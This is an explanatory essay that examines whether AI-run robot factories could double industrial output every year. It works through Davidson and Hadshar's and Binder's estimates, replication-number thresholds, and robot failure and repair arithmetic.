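# Engineers' and economists' objections to a robot-driven industrial explosion

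## The claim that robot factories could double every year

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast growth in physical production, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and more factories. Today, companies can buy more machines, but they can't manufacture more workers to operate them, which limits how much extra machinery is useful. If artificial intelligence (AI) could do all human work, both manual and cognitive, that limit would disappear, because robots could operate the machines that make more robots. A few researchers have estimated how fast such an economy could grow with roughly present-day technology. Their estimates cluster around one doubling a year, whereas physical output today takes decades to double.

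### What doubles, and how to measure it

In these estimates, a whole industrial system copies itself. A robot arm contains motors, gearboxes and chips. Making those takes steel, copper and very pure silicon, which in turn require mines, furnaces and power plants. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar write that an individual robot probably could not replicate itself. They instead picture a set of factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the set as a whole can reproduce.

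The gross replication rate of such a system is the amount of new equipment it produces per year for each unit of equipment it already has. The net replication rate subtracts losses to wear, scrapping and repair, and is the rate at which the stock grows. If $100 billion of equipment produces $80 billion of new equipment a year, while $10 billion of the old equipment wears out each year, the gross rate is 0.8 a year and the net rate is 0.7.

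The doubling time is how long the stock of robots, factories and other productive equipment takes to double. It equals about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the net rate, so the stock in this example doubles in almost exactly a year. At a net rate of 0.35, it would take about two years. At a net rate of zero, the stock never doubles, however much the factories produce.

The question is older than modern AI. The mathematician John von Neumann tried to work out how a machine could be logically organized to build a copy of itself, at first by imagining one that picks its components out of a "sea" of spare parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, recounts that history. The study's participants went on to sketch a self-replicating factory for the Moon, in which a 100-ton "seed" would dig up lunar soil,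 refine it, and make 100 tons of its own components every year. The team adopted the one-year figure as a "strawman" and sized the equipment to fit, and Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, also describe it as an assumption. At that rate, one seed becomes 512 units by the tenth working year. Much of the team's effort went into closure, which is whether a system can make everything it needs. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had reached 90 to 96 percent closure, with items such as microelectronics and ball bearings shipped from Earth as "vitamin parts." Industry on Earth, taken as a whole and with people running it, already has closure, since existing machines make all the machines there are. That is one reason recent estimates start from national economic statistics instead of a blueprint.

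### Two estimates from factory values and robot prices

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how fast the number of robots could double if AI could control them as well as people control their bodies, but physical technology were otherwise the same as today.

The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. A $1 billion factory that makes industrial equipment produces its own worth in one year if it adds $1 billion of value a year (its sales minus the materials and services it buys), and in two years if it adds only $0.5 billion a year. For American manufacturing in 2022, the note puts value added at "$2.6bn" and physical capital at "$5.4bn."

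Those units cannot be right. Opportimes (2026), a business news site, reports Commerce Department data that put manufacturing value added in 2022 at 2,650 billion dollars, and NIST, the federal standards institute, gives $2.3 trillion in 2012 prices. As for the capital, CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a compilation of official statistics, has the accommodation industry alone holding about $579 billion of fixed assets in 2022. Both of the note's figures should therefore read trillions. The slip does no damage, because it affects both numbers equally and only their ratio matters: 5.4 divided by 2.6 is about 2.1 years. (The summary table in the note also prints the formulas for both estimates upside down, with yearly output divided by cost. The worked examples have them the right way up.)

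So the data give a doubling time of about two years, but the headline claim is one year or less. Davidson and Hadshar concede that complex factories often take over a year to build and that they have left out labor costs, very roughly half of the total. They expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the omitted labor. They also suppose that very capable AI managers could get two to four times as much out of the same equipment. That last factor is a judgment that the note doesn't support with any measurement, and it accounts for most of the reduction from two years to one.

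A second gap favors the claim. The 2.1 years is a payback time, which is how long the equipment takes to produce its own value. It would equal the doubling time only if all the new machines sat idle until a complete second set was ready. If every machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the new machines help make the rest. A payback of two years then means continuous growth at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the stock doubles in 0.69 times two years, or about 1.4 years. The NASA team's growth table shows the same effect. If each lunar unit builds one copy of itself a year, the number of units doubles annually. If all the units cooperate on the next copy and each copy joins in on completion, the number grows about 2.7-fold a year, doubling roughly every eight months, and the tenth working year ends with 12,367 units instead of 512.

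Correcting for wear, which value added does not subtract, lengthens the doubling time instead. The manufacturing figures give a gross rate of 0.48 a year. If 8 percent of the equipment wore out annually (a round number, for illustration), the net rate would be 0.40 and the doubling time 1.7 years. The two corrections partly cancel, so the original "about two years" is slightly too long as a reading of the data, before allowing for construction delays or any improvements from AI.

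The second estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so it earns $240,000 a year. They assume the robot costs $100,000, from a range of $30,000 to $150,000, so it would pay for itself in five months.

They reject the five-month figure for two reasons. The price of a robot today includes only a small yearly charge for the factory that made it, perhaps a tenth of the factory's cost. If the number of robots doubled in a year, new factories would be needed within that year, and their whole cost would have to be covered at once. Building a factory in weeks would also cost far more than building it in the usual year or two. They judge that both problems stop mattering at a doubling time of about two years.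 Their check on this is slightly off, because they assume a robot produces six times as much in two years as in five months, when the ratio is 4.8. But the factory is only part of a robot's cost, so two years still looks compatible with the rest of their numbers. Replacing engineers and managers with cheap AI might then halve the cost, which would bring the estimate back to about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method than on the first, and describe the piece as a rough research note. Its conclusions differ slightly between the main text, which gives initial doubling times "on the order of a year," and the appendix, which ends on "a few years, rather than months or decades." For comparison, they report that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each had periods of doubling about every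 two years.

### Binder's input-output calculation

Both estimates leave out parts of the supply chain. Even a robot that pays for itself in months needs electricity, and power stations take longer to pay for themselves. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, tries to cover the entire supply chain in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts that is now the most detailed version of the claim.

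He uses the input-output table, an official account of what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In the United States, the Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the results into a table, most recently for 2017. The row for electricity, for example, lists how many dollars' worth each industry used. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how quickly they wear out.

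Binder keeps the 2017 production methods and changes one thing: robots and computers do all the work that people did. There is no other new technology. He then looks for the fastest rate at which every industry could expand together if nobody consumed anything and all output went back into production. Von Neumann worked out the mathematics for this problem too. In symbols, the condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

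x is the list of each industry's yearly output. Ax is the part that industries use up as materials, power and services, and Dx is the part that replaces worn-out equipment. B is the equipment each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so gBx is the new equipment needed for all of them to grow at the rate g. The answer is the largest g for which some mix of industries balances the equation.

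The growth rate of a single industry takes only simple arithmetic to work out. Suppose each dollar of output uses up 45 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement equipment, leaving 45 cents for expansion. If producing a dollar of output a year takes 75 cents' worth of equipment, the industry can grow at 0.45 divided by 0.75, or 0.6 a year, and double in a little under 14 months. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to Binder's. The real calculation covers 398 industries at once, plus one that makes robots and one that sells computing.

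Binder revised his growth rates down somewhat on May 9, 2026, after recalibrating the robot and computing industries. The table gives the maximum annual growth rate as he adds complications one at a time.

| Complication added | 2017 operating hours | Emergency utilization | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: labor is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers have a cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
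| Mining, oil and gas need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New equipment and buildings arrive with a lag | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

His headline growth rates of 0.59 and 0.95 correspond to doubling times of 1.2 years and nine months. The two calculations share most of their assumptions. In both, he assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that computing needs follow a published middle estimate of what it would take to match a human brain. He also assumes that equipment takes a month on average to enter service, that structures take six, and that everything produced goes into further growth.

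The two differ in how many hours the plants run. Under emergency utilization, every plant is staffed day and night, as in a wartime mobilization, but still stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. Under round-the-clock operation, it runs 168 hours a week with no downtime. No real factory does that, so the 0.95 is best read as a ceiling. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two.

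Much of the engineering dispute is about robots, which the second row of the table covers. At Binder's prices a robot pays for itself in about six weeks, and including the cost of robots and computers lowers the emergency rate only from 0.85 to 0.79, because most of what has to be copied is construction, machinery and metal. Binder (2026) adds in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an essay for general readers, that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. His own table from May does not support this. With robot bodies ten times as expensive and ten times the computing per worker, the emergency rate drops from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from 0.88 years to 1.5. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but the rate would be two-fifths lower. Breakdowns also raise the effective price of robots, since one that is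 broken half the time costs twice as much per hour of work.

The last row depends on how much people choose to consume, which can't be read from production data. In the essay, Binder says an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. That fits the rates near the top of the table better than the headline rates, since halving the headline rate of 0.59 gives a doubling time of about 28 months.

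All of these rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth, and today's economy is far from that mix. Machinery would rise from 1.1 percent of American output to 17 percent, and construction from under 5 percent to almost 20. Binder modeled the changeover separately with a coarser table of 71 industries. In that model, electricity generation, which is already large and needs a great deal of capital to expand, takes about four years to double after full automation and about two more to double again. Robots go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. So even on the proponents' own account, the economy would double every year only some years after full automation, and the first doubling would take a good deal longer.

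Binder considers these estimates conservative because the 2017 methods suited an economy in which labor was expensive and had to be physically present. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he removes offices and other things that only human staff need, brings plants closer to the standard of the best ones, and allows cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. He also lets some industries return to older methods, from as far back as 1947, that used more labor and less machinery. His central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He says several of these steps are uncertain. Objections are better aimed at the figures of 0.59 and 0.95, which rest on much firmer data.

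### What the tables already include

The 2017 tables already account for machine breakdowns, which answers the objection that a calculation on paper ignores them. The tables record what American plants actually produced in a year when conveyor belts jammed, furnaces were shut down for relining and deliveries came late. These stoppages reduced output, which raises the amount of equipment needed per dollar of output. Even the emergency benchmark includes a realistic allowance for downtime.

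Binder's calculation also includes repairs. When a steel mill buys spare bearings or hires a contractor to fix a crane, the purchase counts as one of its inputs. The mill's own mechanics count as labor, which Binder replaces with robots and computing at a cost. For depreciation, the share of equipment lost each year to wear, age or obsolescence, he uses official rates based on the ages at which firms retire their assets. He applies these rates per calendar year, which assumes that running a machine for longer hours does not age it faster. He also reports how much the result changes if it does.

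Anyone who objects on the grounds of breakdowns or maintenance therefore has to show that a robot economy would do worse than American industry did in 2017 under human operation. It might do worse in some respects. The tables contain no data on general-purpose robots doing the work of mechanics and electricians, because hardly any did. In his payback figure, Binder values a robot's labor at $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, which leaves no time for charging or repair. He still considers the figure conservative, because employing a person costs well over the wage. The plants of 2017 were also mostly old and settled, whereas in an economy that doubles every year, at least half of the equipment is less than a year old, and most of the people who knew how to get a new production line working are no longer in the factory.

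### Who objects, and on what grounds

Economists are divided. Trammell and Korinek, who study growth theory and AI, find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise the growth rate dramatically even if humans still did the research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments on both sides and takes the case for explosive growth seriously, but warns against high confidence because the prediction relies on economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. *The limits to explosive growth*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, objects more bluntly that advanced economies struggle to sustain even 3 percent annual growth, and points to the resources that a much larger economy would need. Economists' more technical objections concern diminishing returns, and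 tasks that stay slow or still need humans while everything around them speeds up.

Binder responds to many of these objections by saying he is counting physical output, which can multiply even if haircuts and babysitting do not. He argues that if people still had to perform one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

Engineers point out that robots break down and other robots must repair them, that new plants take months or years to reach their rated output, that physical tests take as long as the physics requires, and that much manufacturing skill has never been written down. Both sides accept some of this. *How fast could robot production scale up*, an analysis by Denain and Rivière for the research group Epoch AI, starts from the premise that production would lag behind even an overnight leap in robot ability. The two sides disagree about how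 long the lag would last and whether production would ever double every year. One reader, reposting Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with Binder, thought the calculations showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little indication of how likely it is.

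## Delay, lower growth rate or no growth: what an objection can show

Breakdowns, slow factory start-ups and the other engineering problems could affect growth in four ways. Growth might start later than the proponents expect. Its rate might be lower by some constant factor. The rate might fall as industry expands. Or machines might wear out faster than they can make replacements, in which case there is no self-sustaining growth. An argument for one of these outcomes usually doesn't support the others.

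### The four outcomes in numbers

Suppose the stock of equipment doubles every year, so after t years it is 2^t times its original size. A one-time five-year delay changes this to 2^(t − 5) once the delay is over, and every later milestone arrives five years late. If growth is three times slower, the stock is 2^(t/3) times its original size, and every milestone takes three times as long.

If the growth rate falls as the system gets larger, so that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent longer than the one before, n doublings take (1.2^n − 1)/0.2 years. A system that cannot replace itself shrinks. If 10 percent of its equipment wears out each year and the rest produces only enough to replace 8 percent of the stock, the net replication rate is −0.02 a year and the stock halves in about 35 years.

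| Case | Twofold | Thousandfold (ten doublings) | Millionfold (twenty doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| Five-year delay | 6 years | 15 years | 25 years |
| Three times slower | 3 years | 30 years | 60 years |
| Each doubling 20 percent longer | 1 year | 26 years | 187 years |
| Below replacement | never | never | never |

The falling rate is hard to recognize early. In this example the first three doublings take 3.6 years instead of 3, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in real data. The nineteenth doubling takes almost 27 years, longer than an economy growing at 3 percent a year takes to double. A few years of very fast growth would therefore not show that it could continue.

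Only some delays happen once. Inventing a usable robot hand is a one-time delay, but every new factory takes time to build, and a wait that recurs in each generation lowers the growth rate. Construction lags therefore reduce the growth rates in Binder's table.

One-time delays can also be long. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works through an example in which computing power keeps growing and physical tasks need far more of it than cognitive tasks do. Machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The numbers are illustrative, but the example still ends in full automation, some 80 years later than progress in cognitive work alone would suggest.

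### How much a constant factor matters

A thousandfold expansion of industry takes ten doublings. That is 10 years if industry doubles every year, 30 years if it doubles every three years, and 100 years if it doubles every ten. At 3 percent annual growth, one doubling takes about 23 years and a thousandfold expansion takes more than 230.

The three-year case resembles current growth in robot production. Denain and Rivière find that production of most kinds of robot is growing exponentially, with an average doubling time of about three years. However, doubling one small industry that draws on all the others is much easier than doubling everything at once. A ten-year doubling time means growth of about 7 percent a year. That would be remarkable for the whole world, but national economies have grown that fast before, and few people would call it an explosion.

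Some objections are explicitly about a factor of this kind. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, notes that complex organisms reproduce more slowly than simple ones. Bacteria can double within a day, while human populations grow by perhaps 4 percent a year at best. An economy that has to make computer chips might likewise take years to double, rather than the months suggested by Shulman, a researcher who expects very fast growth. Shulman accepts that the trend is real. He attributes much of it to the effort of finding food, and notes that within six weeks, farm chickens with unlimited feed grow far larger than wild adults. Humans also spend years learning, whereas developers can copy a trained AI in full. If he is right, the comparison with large animals makes machines look too slow. Neither argument bears on whether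 the machines can replace themselves at all.

### The lifetime replication number

The lifetime replication number is how many copies of itself a unit of equipment helps to make before it wears out. It equals the gross replication rate multiplied by the average working life. A machine that lasts ten years and contributes 0.8 of a copy a year has a lifetime replication number of 8. If R is this number and L the working life in years, then

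net replication rate = (R − 1)/L

When R is above one, each generation of machines is larger than the last, so the stock grows. When R is one, the machines only replace themselves and the stock stays constant. When R is below one, the stock shrinks, even if each machine looks good on its own.

Epidemiologists use the same threshold. *Emergence* (2025) defines the reproduction number R₀ as the average number of uninfected people who catch a disease from one infected person. An outbreak can grow if R₀ is above one and dies out if it is below one. How fast it grows also depends on how quickly each infection leads to the next. Similarly, with a lifetime replication number of 2, a stock of equipment that lasts one year doubles in about eight months, while a stock that lasts twenty years doubles in about fourteen years. The analogy also covers falling rates. As people recover and become immune,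 each infected person infects fewer others, and the epidemic slows and then shrinks.

Near the threshold, small losses have large effects. Take machines that last ten years, and keep halving what each one produces:

- At 0.8 of a copy a year, the stock doubles in 1.0 year.
- At 0.4, it takes 2.3 years.
- At 0.2, it takes 6.9 years.
- At 0.1, it never doubles.

Cutting factory output by a constant factor lengthens the doubling time by a larger factor, and a large enough cut stops growth altogether.

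Two estimates suggest that an automated economy would be well above the threshold. In the data behind *The AI Industrial Explosion*, equipment typically depreciates by 10 to 20 percent a year and structures by 2 to 4 percent, so an even mix of the two would lose 6 to 12 percent. Adding that loss to Binder's net rate of 0.59, then dividing by the loss, gives a lifetime replication number of very roughly 6 to 11. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows $25,000 a year for electricity, computing, maintenance and other depreciation on a robot that costs $100,000, and still finds that a doubling time measured in months could be possible.

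On these figures, an objection would have to cut output per machine at least sixfold to stop growth completely. Breakdowns or slow factories alone are unlikely to do that. But three problems that each halved output would together cut it eightfold, which would stop growth if the true number were near the lower end of that range and leave that number barely above one if it were near the upper end. A joint calculation is needed to tell whether the real problems combine in this way. The depreciation rates also come from ordinary American plants, so the margin would be much smaller for a robot that wore out within a few months.

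Copies also have to be as good as the originals. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes von Neumann on a critical size below which automata can build only automata simpler than themselves, and above which the process can become "explosive." He was concerned with complexity and never defined the threshold precisely, but the worry applies to quality in general. If each generation of robots were only 90 percent as capable as the one that built it, the tenth would be about 35 percent as capable as the original.

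### When the threshold depends on size

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, apply the same ratio to humanoid robots, treating production as a kind of fertility and retirement as mortality. They let each robot's contribution depend on how many robots there are:

net growth rate = r × e^(Ka) − d

Here r is the gross replication rate when robots are few, d is the share retired each year, and a is the size of the stock. K determines whether robots become more or less productive as their number grows.

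If K is negative, growth slows and then stops. Suppose r is 0.8, d is 0.1, and every addition equal to the original stock lowers each robot's output by about 1 percent. The stock initially doubles about once a year, but it levels off at roughly 208 times its starting size, short of a thousandfold increase, because the lifetime replication number has fallen to one. A falling growth rate doesn't always lead to a ceiling. In the earlier example, where each doubling took 20 percent longer than the one before, growth kept slowing but never stopped.

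If K is positive, robots help each other, for instance because a larger industry can support more specialized factories. A system that starts below the threshold might then grow if it were large enough. So even if a small robot-run settlement failed to sustain itself, a large one might succeed.

Robots with a lifetime replication number above one can also grow slowly. In one of Zaccone and colleagues' examples, robots last ten years and each contributes 0.13 of a new robot a year, which gives a replication number of 1.3. Their net growth rate is 3% a year, so by themselves they would double in about 23 years, much like an ordinary economy. There could also be many robots even if the number were below one. The same model has a baseline in which factories organized by people produce a billion humanoids by 2050 and almost four billion by 2100, with no contribution from the robots themselves.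 These are scenarios, since nobody has data on how robots' productivity depends on their number. Zaccone and colleagues chose an exponential form for that relationship because it was the simplest option.

### The reply that objections only change the timing

Proponents usually answer that practical obstacles would delay or slow growth without changing the eventual outcome. Binder argues that the time needed to adopt human-level AI across the economy would at worst delay an industrial explosion. He writes that nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of adoption is "a rounding error" compared with that uncertainty. On fossil fuels, he similarly argues that an economy running on solar and nuclear power at today's costs would double in closer to two years than one, which slows growth but does not stop it.

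This is a good reply to an objection that shows only a short delay. It also works against a growth rate lowered by a constant factor, if the only question is whether industry eventually becomes a thousand times larger. It does not work against a growth rate that falls with size, because the slowdown then increases as industry grows. In the table, the falling rate makes a thousandfold expansion 2.6 times slower and a millionfold expansion more than nine times slower. The reply also fails if the lifetime replication number is below one, because then there is no sustained growth to slow down. Before using the reply, Binder has to show that the obstacles leave the system well above replacement and do not get worse with size.

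Even where the reply succeeds, the constant factor can matter a great deal to governments. An economy that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in the five years between the Census Bureau surveys behind Binder's tables, compared with 3.2-fold if it doubled every three years and 1.4-fold if it doubled every ten. At the one-year rate, official statistics would be useless by the time anyone compiled them, and legislatures, courts and regulators would have similar trouble keeping up.

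The same goes for rivalry between countries. Binder notes that a two-year head start gives a country four times its rival's production if output doubles every year. The same head start gives a lead of 1.6 to 1 if output doubles every three years, and about 1.15 to 1 if it doubles every ten. The introduction to the Shulman interview at 80,000 Hours warns that countries that delay could find their rivals' economies 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as large as their own. A country would take a little over three years to build a tenfold lead over a rival that stood still if its output doubled every year, and 33 years if it doubled every ten. In the slower case, a country that held back at first would have decades to reconsider. Smaller leads may matter too, and a twofold lead over a country standing still takes only one doubling. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation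 between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance.

### Possible rates and likely ones

Binder's figures are maximum rates, which assume full automation, the best mix of industries and complete reinvestment. Even a correct calculation of this kind is weak evidence of how likely an industrial explosion is, because the probability depends mostly on whether those conditions will ever hold. Binder partly agrees. He writes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right, though he regards this as a claim about technology and not about economics. Examples from biology have the same limitation. *Preparing for the Intelligence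 Explosion* mentions floating plants that double their biomass in less than 48 hours, which shows that self-copying systems can be very fast but not that anyone will build factories that work that way.

Informed people disagree widely about the underlying technology. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, proposes a milestone at which AI systems, together with the robots, power plants and chip factories that support them, could keep making more copies of themselves if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debates when this will happen with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 percent within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it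 never happens.

Much of this disagreement is about delay. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. Lee expects the practical side to take much longer, citing repair costs and unwritten know-how. He estimates 10 to 20 years from a working prototype of a human-equivalent robot to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired ones.

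That estimate implies faster growth than it seems to. Going from a thousand such robots to 100 million in 20 years would take almost 17 doublings, or one about every 14 months. This rate is not a forecast for the whole economy, because human-run industry would be building the robots from a tiny base. Still, Lee's skepticism is mainly about when a good enough robot will exist, and whether one ever will.

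The milestone is also stricter than an industrial explosion requires. Production could grow very quickly while people still did a few of the jobs, and Lee himself thinks that AI directing human workers through cameras and earpieces could run a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything. A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, defines a weaker milestone, "adequacy", as the first point at which machines could produce anything at all in a sector without people. That would not be enough for an industrial explosion, because machines could meet the definition and still have a lifetime replication number below one, making a few new robots each year while more of the old ones wore out.

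## How often robots fail and how many are working at a time

A broken robot slows industrial growth because it produces nothing until it is repaired, and the repair takes labor that could have gone into new equipment. In an industrial explosion, that labor would have to come from other robots, which also break down. Maintenance engineers have measured breakdowns and repairs for decades, and their arithmetic shows how unreliable robots would have to be before they could no longer keep up with their own repairs.

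### Failure rate, repair time and availability

The failure rate is the number of breakdowns per hour of operation. If the rate is constant, its inverse is the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average number of operating hours from one breakdown to the next. The mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a breakdown until the machine works again, including any wait for a mechanic or a spare part. Availability is the share of time a machine is fit to work:

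availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

*The Review of Reliability Factors Related to Industrial Robo* (2020) gives the example of the Unimate, the first industrial robot. It ran for 500 hours on average between breakdowns, and repairs took 8 hours, so it was available about 98 percent of the time (500/508).

Mean time between failures (MTBF) measures how often robots break down, not how long they last. Steve Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, cites manufacturers' ratings of up to 100,000 hours, more than 11 years of nonstop running, and mocks a claim that a new robot would last up to 43 years before failing. If 100 arms rated at 100,000 hours ran nonstop for a year, they would have about nine breakdowns in total. Each arm would still wear out, typically after 10 to 15 years.

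Failure rates also change with age. New machines often fail because of defects in parts or assembly, a pattern engineers call infant mortality. Breakdowns then occur at random and at a low, fairly steady rate until gears, bearings and brakes wear out and the rate climbs. A graph of failure rate against age is shaped like a bathtub. Manufacturers can catch many early defects by running each robot before they ship it, and ANSI's *American National Standard for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1992) sets minimum tests for this purpose.

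If the number of robots doubled every year, about 6 percent would be less than a month old, compared with under 1 percent if the number stayed constant and each robot lasted ten years. Only about 3 percent would be over five years old, compared with half in the constant case. Early defects would therefore matter more than they do in today's factories, and wear would matter less.

### From one joint to a million robots

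Parts are "in series" when the failure of any one of them stops the whole machine, and their failure rates add up. If a robot has 30 joints in series, each with an MTBF of 30,000 hours, the joints together fail on average 30 times in 30,000 hours, so the robot has an MTBF of 1,000 hours.

Thirty joints is a realistic number for a humanoid. Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 reducers, the gearboxes between motors and joints, in a typical one. They also report that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand. Adding 100 actuators with the same mean time between failures (MTBF) as the 30 joints would cut the robot's MTBF to about 230 hours, although a robot with one broken finger could still do much of its work.

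A million robots with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 1,000 hours, running day and night, would break down about 24,000 times a day. But if each repair took 10 hours, only about 10,000 robots would be out of action at any moment, so availability would be 99 percent.

With an MTBF of 40 hours and the same 10-hour repairs, availability falls to 40/50, or 80 percent. About 200,000 robots would be out of action at a time, and the other 800,000 would have a total of 480,000 breakdowns a day.

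The labor that a repair takes is usually less than the time the robot is out of action, since a robot may wait six hours for a part that another robot then fits in four. Let M be the MTBF, R the hours out of action per breakdown, and h the hours of robot labor per repair. Every M hours of work bring one breakdown, which costs h hours of work, so repair takes up a share h/M of all working time. The share of all hours left for production is

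M/(M + R) × (1 − h/M) = (M − h)/(M + R)

The table uses 10 hours out of action and 4 hours of labor per repair.

| MTBF | Availability | Working time spent on repair | All hours left for production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 99% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 200 hours | 95% | 2% | 93% |
| 40 hours | 80% | 10% | 72% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 29% | 100% | 0% |

When the robots' mean time between failures (MTBF) equals the hours of labor per repair, repairs take up all their labor. If the MTBF is any shorter, the robots cannot keep up with their own breakdowns. The limit is 4 hours under the repair time assumed here, and it would rise to 12 hours if robot mechanics took three times as long.

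Above the limit, breakdowns slow growth without stopping it, and the effect can be small. A robot that produces 72 percent of the time costs about 1.4 times as much per useful hour as one that never stops, and a robot that produces 30 percent of the time costs 3.3 times as much. When Binder made robot bodies and computing ten times as expensive in his model, the growth rate fell by about two-fifths, so even with robots that produce 30 percent of the time, the modeled economy would still grow fast.

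But the formula assumes that robots can fix every fault. Suppose instead that they cannot fix one breakdown in 100 and have to scrap the machine. A robot would then last over 11 years on average with an MTBF of 1,000 hours, but only about seven months with an MTBF of 40 hours. At Binder's prices a robot pays for itself in about six weeks, so seven months would be enough. But a robot that contributed 0.8 of a copy of itself a year would make less than half a copy before it was scrapped, so its lifetime replication number would be well below one. Salvaged parts would recover some of the loss. Frequent breakdowns are therefore most dangerous when robots are expensive and cannot repair some faults.

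### Production lines, buffers and spare robots

A breakdown in one machine on a production line can also stop the others. Suppose a line has 20 stations that pass parts directly from one to the next, and each station is available 99 percent of the time. The line runs only when all 20 are working, which happens about 82 percent of the time (0.99^20). If each station were available 95 percent of the time, the line would run 36 percent of the time, or just under half the time if stations could not break down while the line was stopped.

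Factories reduce these losses with buffers, small stocks of half-finished parts between stations. If a line makes one part a minute and a typical repair takes 12 minutes, a buffer of 12 parts keeps the next station supplied during the repair. With very large buffers, the line would produce at the rate of its worst station, here 99 percent. But buffers take up space and materials, and no reasonable buffer covers a repair that lasts for days.

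Spare robots can keep a line running during long repairs. A welding arm bolted to the floor is hard to replace quickly, but one general-purpose robot could walk or roll into another's place. If robots have the poor MTBF of 40 hours and a replacement takes over in six minutes, each station is available 99.75 percent of the time, and a line of 20 runs about 95 percent of the time even without buffers. Each broken robot still takes 10 hours to return to service, so the factory needs 25 robots for 20 stations on average, plus a few more because breakdowns sometimes bunch together.

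Large factories need the fewest spares per working robot. If each robot is available 80 percent of the time, a remote site that needs only one would have to keep three to have one available 99 percent of the time.

### What factories have measured

Published figures for the mean time between failures (MTBF) of industrial arms range from 500 to 100,000 hours. Most of the high figures come from manufacturers. They declare averages of 50,000 to 60,000 hours, according to *The Review of Reliability Factors Related to Industrial Robo*. Toyota achieved the best result among users when its engineers analyzed the defects of 300 robots on a car assembly line and raised the MTBF to about 30,000 hours. *The robot reliability design and improvement method* (Sakai and Amasaka, 2007) describes their approach, which combined statistical analysis of failures with component screening and more reliable designs.

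Other plants have reported much lower figures. *Case Study on Reliability of Automotive Painting Shop Robots* (2015) uses seven years of maintenance records from a car plant and finds that the robots' chances of running 10,000 hours without a failure ranged from 15 to 62 percent. The study assumes a constant failure rate, so the chance of running t hours without failure is e^(−t/MTBF), and those percentages correspond to MTBFs of about 5,300 to 21,000 hours. *Study on robots failures in automotive painting line* (Majid and Fudzin, 2017) reports an MTBF of 5,280 hours for its worst robot, almost the same as the bottom of that range, and finds that servo motors were the main cause of failure.

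*A report on robot reliability and safety in Canada* (Dhillon and Aleem, 2000), a survey of robot users, gives the lowest modern figures. The most common mean time between failures was 500 to 1,000 hours. Most companies needed 1 to 4 hours for a repair, though many needed more than 10. A robot that averaged 500 hours between failures and took 10 hours to repair would still be available 98 percent of the time. Users complained that manufacturers often supplied ineffective maintenance manuals, which would also be a problem for robots doing the repairs.

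A robot arm needs grippers, clamps, sensors and conveyors to do useful work, and the complete robot cell stops far more often than the arm. Sickler, whose company sells robot-monitoring software and so has a reason to stress the problem, cites published research on more than 400 factories. The average cell worked 88 percent of the time and ran for 87 minutes between stops. The cause was outside the robot in 80 percent of cases, and workers fixed three-quarters of those problems within 12 minutes. Of the faults in the robot, a quarter were broken parts such as gears and bearings. Another 45 percent were positioning errors, which can happen when something bumps the equipment.

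An average stop of about 12 minutes every 87 minutes of running would take up roughly 14 percent of working time if one worker attended to it throughout, compared with 10 percent for the robot that breaks down every 40 hours and takes 4 hours of labor to repair. Binder's growth rates already allow for these stoppages, but robots would have to take over the many small jobs that human operators now do to keep ordinary automation running.

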